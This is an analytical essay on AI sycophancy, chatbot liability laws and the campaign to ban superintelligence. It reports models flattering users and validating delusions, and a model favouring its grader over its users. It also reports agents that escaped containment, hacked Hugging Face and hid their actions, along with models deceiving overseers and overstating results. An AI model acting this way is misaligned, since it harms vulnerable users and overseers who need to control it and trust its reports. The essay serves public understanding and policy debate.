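A slight preference for flattery among people who rate a model's answers can train the model to flatter much more often. Suppose they choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from its original behavior. In the standard formula, training multiplies the model's original odds of flattering the user by 1.5 to the power of 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that used to flatter people half the time would then do so about 98% of the time. Real training rarely reaches this theoretical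 limit, but it pushes the model in the same direction.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that accidentally made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, more sycophantic. Users soon posted examples of absurd flattery, including praise for a person who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI said it had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off", but its test scores were good, users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release.

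Users can also defend a sycophantic model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many people objected to losing GPT-4o's warmth that the company quickly restored it for paying customers, though it removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering may therefore lose customers to one that does not.

Experiments suggest that people are poor judges of what flattery does to them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng and colleagues (2025), tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers as better. Training the next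 model on ratings like these would make it flatter people more.

Sycophancy is especially dangerous when the user's belief is a delusion. Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations in which a simulated user gradually became delusional. The models tended to support the delusions instead of challenging them, and they suggested getting help in only about a third of the messages where they should have. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, and the OpenAI test scores in the table suggest that retraining can help a lot. But OpenAI chose and graded those tests itself. When it asked outside clinicians to compare the October model with GPT-4o, they found that the October model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, a smaller improvement than the automated scores imply.

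Sycophancy is an alignment failure because developers want a helpful model, but their training rewards one that people approve of. It may not explain every case in court, since a model whose safeguards fail can give dangerous information without flattering anyone. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admits that its filters sometimes failed to block harmful content and that it needed to make its safeguards reliable in long conversations.

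### Crisis messages, age checks and the law

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, was one of the first laws on companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship. Companies must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring suicidal users to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must also block sexual images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York also requires crisis referrals and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human.

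These rules could save lives, because a suicidal person who sees a helpline number at the right moment may call it. But a thoroughly sycophantic chatbot could comply with nearly all of them. It could tell a man that he is a prophet and that his family is plotting against him, as long as it reminded him every three hours that he was talking to a machine. The crisis procedure might never apply, because he might never mention suicide.

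Age limits would not have applied to most of the people in the early lawsuits. The plaintiffs' memorandum describes eight cases, five of them over suicides. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a summary by the law professor Eugene Volokh, gives the ages of the dead as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. A perfectly enforced ban on users under 18 would have kept only the 16-year-old and the 17-year-old away from ChatGPT. Even so, the GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, concentrates on banning companion chatbots for minors and making companies verify users' ages.

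Legislators have tried to regulate sycophancy directly. California's AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably put validating their beliefs ahead of the facts or their safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, the same day he signed SB 243, because he thought it might amount to a complete ban on such chatbots for minors. His concern was reasonable, because no developer can guarantee that a model will never flatter a child. In 2026 Washington State adopted a narrower rule, due to take effect in January 2027. It requires companies to take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques when the user is a minor, including excessive praise meant to create attachment or prolong use. This rule comes much closer to addressing the cause, but it does not protect adults.

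Sycophancy is hard to define in a law because a chatbot should agree with users who are right and be kind to users who are distressed. Even the clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A law could avoid some of this difficulty by requiring companies to test each new model for sycophancy, let outsiders check the tests and publish the results. Judges would then not have to decide how much praise is too much. Such a rule would have exposed the gap in OpenAI's testing in April 2025.

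### A real fault and an unknown toll

Sycophancy is a real fault. Researchers have measured it in many models, and OpenAI has admitted releasing one that was too sycophantic. Chatbots have probably also worsened the mental health of some vulnerable people. The courts will have to decide whether chatbots caused particular deaths, and nobody yet knows whether they cause more deaths than they prevent.

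We therefore can't say whether public concern is too great. Treating a million suicidal users a week as a measure of the damage certainly overstates what the evidence shows, but the concern doesn't depend entirely on that number. A company that discovers its product encourages delusions should fix it even if the product helps most people, just as a drug company should warn patients about a rare but dangerous side effect.

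The lawsuits target the cause better than most of the laws do, because plaintiffs have named sycophancy as a defect. A trial could force OpenAI to explain in public how it trained GPT-4o. Possible damages also give companies a reason to protect adults as well as children. But settlements like Garcia's can leave the facts and the law unresolved. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would remove one obstacle to these suits by stating that AI systems are products, so that people could sue over defective designs.

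It is too early to know whether the new rules work. Starting in July 2027, California will require chatbot companies to report how often they refer users to crisis services. The reports will not show whether the referrals helped or what the chatbot wrote next.

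## The campaign to stop superintelligence

The campaign against superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, aims to prevent something that has not happened yet, while families who sue chatbot companies object to harm they say has already happened. The campaigners worry mainly about losing control of AI, which brings them closer than any other part of the backlash to what alignment researchers fear. It is less clear how near the danger is, or whether the laws they propose would reduce it.

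### The statement of October 2025

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of powerful technologies, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, President Obama's former adviser Susan Rice, a retired head of the American armed forces, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates.

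Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) recalls that the same institute called for a six-month halt to AI training in March 2023, which companies ignored. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a different statement, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. None of the three was among the announced signatories of the 2025 petition to ban superintelligence.

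Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the petition, said the proposal was not really a ban, only a demand for adequate safety measures. Whether it would work as a ban depends on whether anyone could meet its conditions. AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, and a law would have to define the "broad" agreement that a petition can leave undefined. If "broad" means nine scientists in ten, the prohibition might last for generations, but if it means six in ten, one encouraging result might end it.

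### Support for a ban

Americans' support for a ban depends on what pollsters offer as the alternative. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. According to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred a temporary ban to no rules by 63% to 17%. But they preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%.

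Support for a ban is higher in polls that do not offer standards as an alternative. In September, 68% of voters backed the AI pause bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a poll in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

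Campaigners sometimes claim more than their polls show. The Future of Life Institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, based on a survey in which only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. But 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development, so about a fifth chose neither option. The institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* also reports that 64% wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe.

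The most consistent finding is that people want to keep control of AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, including 83% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, so these figures are probably somewhat too high. But alignment researchers would also ask for an off switch, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee one for a system that might resist being switched off.

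### Protests and violence

Few of the people who want a pause have protested for one. In September 2025 a man went on hunger strike for several weeks outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices, and small groups have since marched on the offices of AI companies. Luccioni and LaCroix mention larger protests against AI in India, Britain and France, but the protesters' concerns vary, with some posters showing killer robots and others surveillance cameras.

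Early on April 10, 2026, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to a gate but injured nobody. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old at OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document about the danger AI posed to humanity. Two days later police arrested two other people after a reported shooting outside the house, though it is not clear that the shooting had anything to do with AI. Pause AI, a group that campaigns for a halt to training the most advanced AI models, condemned the violence.

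Other attacks have been against property. Activists threw balloons full of acid at a data center under construction in Amsterdam, and vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Mila was a poor target even by the vandals' own standards, because its founder, Bengio, is one of the best-known supporters of a prohibition on superintelligence.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

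Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill has not become law.

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that matched human performance across a broad range of tasks. Dropping "match" narrowed the ban, since some existing models arguably met the earlier definition.

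The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more arithmetic operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. People who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and the government could dissolve companies that broke it.

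The threshold is low by current standards. The chips that AI companies were buying in 2023 can each do about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach 10<sup>25</sup> in about a month. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took about twice that much computing to train in 2022. The pause would therefore stop all frontier training, as the sponsors intend, and also much work on models that nobody now considers dangerous.

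### Precursor traits

The most disputed part of the bill would ban six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six include the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, own, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of these traits.

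Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that existing models have these traits. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A company often can't tell whether a model will deceive people before training it, so going ahead with training might count as reckless.

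This criticism is right about the bill's wording. Any chatbot that can write fiction can write a convincing lie, so a ban on the capacity to deceive would cover nearly all chatbots. The bill could also obstruct safety research, because researchers train small deceptive models to find out whether their tests can detect the deception. Unless the law made an exception, owning such a model would be a crime.

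But it makes sense to regulate precursors, because nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow humanity, and by the time a system could, it would be too late to ban it. A better draft would replace each broad trait with a test and a limit. For example, it might cover models that can complete more than a set share of AI research projects without human help, or that deceive their overseers in more than a set share of trials.

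Some people who worry about AI think the bill goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants an agency for AI and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) he opposes a permanent ban by one country. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

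A ban in one country might also move the work abroad. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but President Trump told the United Nations that September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he described the pursuit of superintelligence as a race with a winner. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, the danger might arrive later, but American officials would have less power over it.

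### Narrower laws and drafts

A disaster often helps pass whatever bills are ready, as happened with the drug laws of 1938 and 1962. Several narrower AI measures are already law or in draft. The table compares the main ones with the Sanders-Casar bill.

| Measure | Status | What it requires | Main weakness against loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents | Companies choose their own limits |
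| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Companies choose their own limits |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Planned federal bill | Licenses, resident auditors and no self-improving AI without approval | Needs an expert agency that does not exist yet |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in Congress | Pause large training runs and never build superintelligence or its precursors | Precursor traits describe many existing models |

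In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. He signed SB 53 a year later. Its definition of a catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control, and it requires companies to report some incidents in which a model deceives its developer. Few laws anywhere deal so directly with what alignment researchers fear. But a company can comply by following a weak plan, and the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check its tests.

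New York's legislature first passed a RAISE Act that would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it close to SB 53.

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would go much further. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), it would ban models that improve themselves, or that change their own goals or shutdown controls, until an agency approved them. Employees who disabled a kill switch could face criminal charges. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report to the agency, much like the permanent inspectors at nuclear power plants, whose program the government expanded after Three Mile Island.

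Casar has also proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which in turn designs still better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it. In December a California state senator introduced a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and requirements for human oversight and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

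A ban on using AI to build AI would address a real danger, that AI research might move faster than people can check it, but the ban is hard to define. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a ban on any use of AI to build AI would outlaw ordinary programming tools. A ban only on research without any human involvement would be easy to evade by having someone click "approve" a thousand times a day. A workable rule would probably have to specify which decisions a person must make and how much time they must have to make them.

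Suppose AI agents escaped from a laboratory next year and shut down computers at several hospitals, and Congress had only one bill ready. A copy of SB 53 would require companies to publish plans for avoiding a repeat. The Sanders-Casar bill might outlaw many useful models, and Congress might then have to undo it. Resident auditors would be more likely to catch such a problem before the next escape, so it would help to have a bill requiring them drafted in advance.

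### Evidence on loss of control

Researchers have now observed several of the failures that could lead to loss of control, though on a small scale. Højmark and colleagues, who found an OpenAI model ignoring a user to score well with its grader, also tested whether training makes this behavior more common. They took versions of o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then checked which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward seeking, but safety training might reduce it, and a model that seeks a high score would not necessarily try to take over.

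Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find answers to their assignment. They told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, and tried to hide what they were doing. People regained control, and the agents seem to have been trying only to complete the task. Still, this was a real break-in at another company that combined reward seeking, deception and a temporary loss of control.

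Two months later OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that, according to the company's safety chief, the model had fallen short in alignment tests. It was reportedly more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 suggests that safety tests can stop a release. But when a company retrains a model until it passes, outsiders can't easily tell whether the deception is gone or only harder to detect.

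In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying its release could help other developers go faster.

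The pace of AI development could double without runaway self-improvement. Suppose half the time needed to build a new model goes on work that AI can do, and the other half on work that needs people. If AI did its half instantly, the pace would only double, and it could keep rising only if AI also took over the human half. A doubled pace would still be a problem for safety, because staff who used to have six months to test a model would have three.

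### How near the danger is

Some evidence suggests that the human half will be hard to replace. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a test in which two models were given thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew about the method, did better but didn't fully solve the task.

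Experts also disagree about timing. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did, which would give people time to adapt and keep control.

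Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for hospitals and law firms, which are slow to change how they work, than for AI laboratories, which can adopt a new model the day they finish training it. Erdil is one of the more cautious forecasters, but even his 20% chance within about two years is a reason to prepare. None of these views supports treating disaster as certain or impossible.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

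On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

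Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, as does work at other companies. Six weeks of extra safety work could still be useful if it uncovers a serious fault. But the estimate shows why campaigners want rules that apply to every company, since a company that stops alone gives up some of its lead without slowing the field much.

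### The inverted panic

Luccioni and LaCroix see fear of superintelligence as an inverted moral panic. In Cohen's account of moral panics, moral entrepreneurs raise the alarm about a despised group they don't belong to. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the main people raising the alarm about AI are the executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies that build it, and that the folk devil is a fictional, all-powerful version of a commercial product rather than an unpopular group of people.

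They think this benefits the companies. Saying a product could end civilization implies it is enormously powerful and therefore valuable. It makes conflicts over jobs, water and copyright look like technical puzzles for the companies' own engineers. It can justify licenses and other rules that large companies can afford and small rivals cannot. It also lets a company blame "rogue" AI for its own mistakes. They describe the Hugging Face incident as a security failure at OpenAI that people should have judged under ordinary law.

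They have a point about responsibility. If a zoo's tiger escapes, the zoo should pay for the damage, however clever the tiger was. Making OpenAI liable would give it a good reason to build better containment. But the agents' behavior still matters, because a security engineer needs to know that the contained system is looking for a way out and hiding its efforts.

Luccioni and LaCroix also assume much of what they need to prove. Alarm is only a moral panic if it exceeds the harm, and they don't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. They show that companies can profit from fear, which is a reason to discount what executives say, but not what independent tests find. One headline they cite as alarmism is about a warning in an Anthropic securities filing. Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of marketing.

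### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is easier to test. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to read different headlines about AI, some warning of catastrophe and others describing present harms or benefits.

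People who read about AI catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and false information. This is evidence against the idea that worrying more about extinction leaves people less worried about other risks. Every group was more concerned about the present harms than about catastrophe.

The experiments measured what people said shortly after reading a few headlines. They can't show whether years of coverage would have a different effect, or whether debate about extinction takes up time that legislators would otherwise spend on water or copyright. But events in 2026 don't suggest much crowding out. Opposition to data centers, which is mostly about local harms, grew rapidly in the same year that Congress received a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios notes that Sanders and Bannon have also both campaigned against data centers.

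### Warnings from people outside the companies

Many of the people raising the alarm have nothing obvious to gain from the companies' success. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about AI's dangers. Bengio and Russell are academics. Khanna said he based his bill on talks with safety nonprofits rather than on requests from AI executives.

The 2025 signatories also include the economist Daron Acemoglu. Luccioni and LaCroix end their paper with his argument that the way companies are developing AI could worsen job losses. Acemoglu also supports a prohibition on superintelligence, so he evidently does not think one concern has to displace the other.

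Outsiders can have their own interests. Campaign groups raise money and academics gain attention by warning of disaster. Outsiders may also have picked up their fears from the companies. But the inverted panic cannot explain why they would demand laws that could put the companies out of business. An executive who wanted rules to keep out small rivals would be unlikely to choose a bill with a "corporate death penalty".

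Luccioni and LaCroix's concern about small companies is more relevant to Khanna's bill, with its licenses, auditors and insurance. A law can reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers. SB 53's main duties, for example, apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Powerful folk devils

For most of the campaigners, the folk devils are company leaders rather than imaginary machines. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, describes the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. These leaders can defend themselves far better than Cohen's teenagers could. In 2025, AI investors and executives helped start a political fund with more than $100 million. The fund then campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored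 the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress.

This reduces some of the usual dangers of a moral panic. Legislators are unlikely to pass a harsh law against AI executives without hearing their side, and the executives can usually get a bad clause removed. But they may also get good clauses removed, as the changes to the RAISE Act suggest, and money did not prevent the firebomb attack on Altman.

Hostility to particular executives can also misdirect the campaign. Reward seeking comes from how companies train models, and competition encourages every company to train them quickly. If voters forced out one unpopular executive, their successor would use the same methods and face the same rivals.

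### What can be judged so far

The harm is real in that models have deceived people, broken into computers and evaded supervision. The campaign is about a much larger harm, a permanent loss of control. This has not happened, and nobody knows how likely it is.

We can't yet say whether public concern matches the danger, but the public's demands are moderate. Most voters prefer safety standards to a ban, and few name AI as the country's most important problem. Requiring companies to show that they can control a system before they build it would be reasonable even if the risk were near the low end of experts' estimates.

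This part of the backlash targets the cause more directly than the others, because campaigners want to change which systems companies build and how they test them. The Sanders-Casar bill does this clumsily. Resident auditors and mandatory tests would target it more precisely, particularly if other countries adopted them too.

Evidence is scarcest on whether the rules will last and work. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, the RAISE Act has not taken effect, and Congress has passed neither a ban nor a licensing law. If no catastrophe occurs, it would also be hard to tell whether the rules prevented one. Regulators could at least count smaller failures, such as agents escaping containment, and see whether they become rarer as models become more capable.
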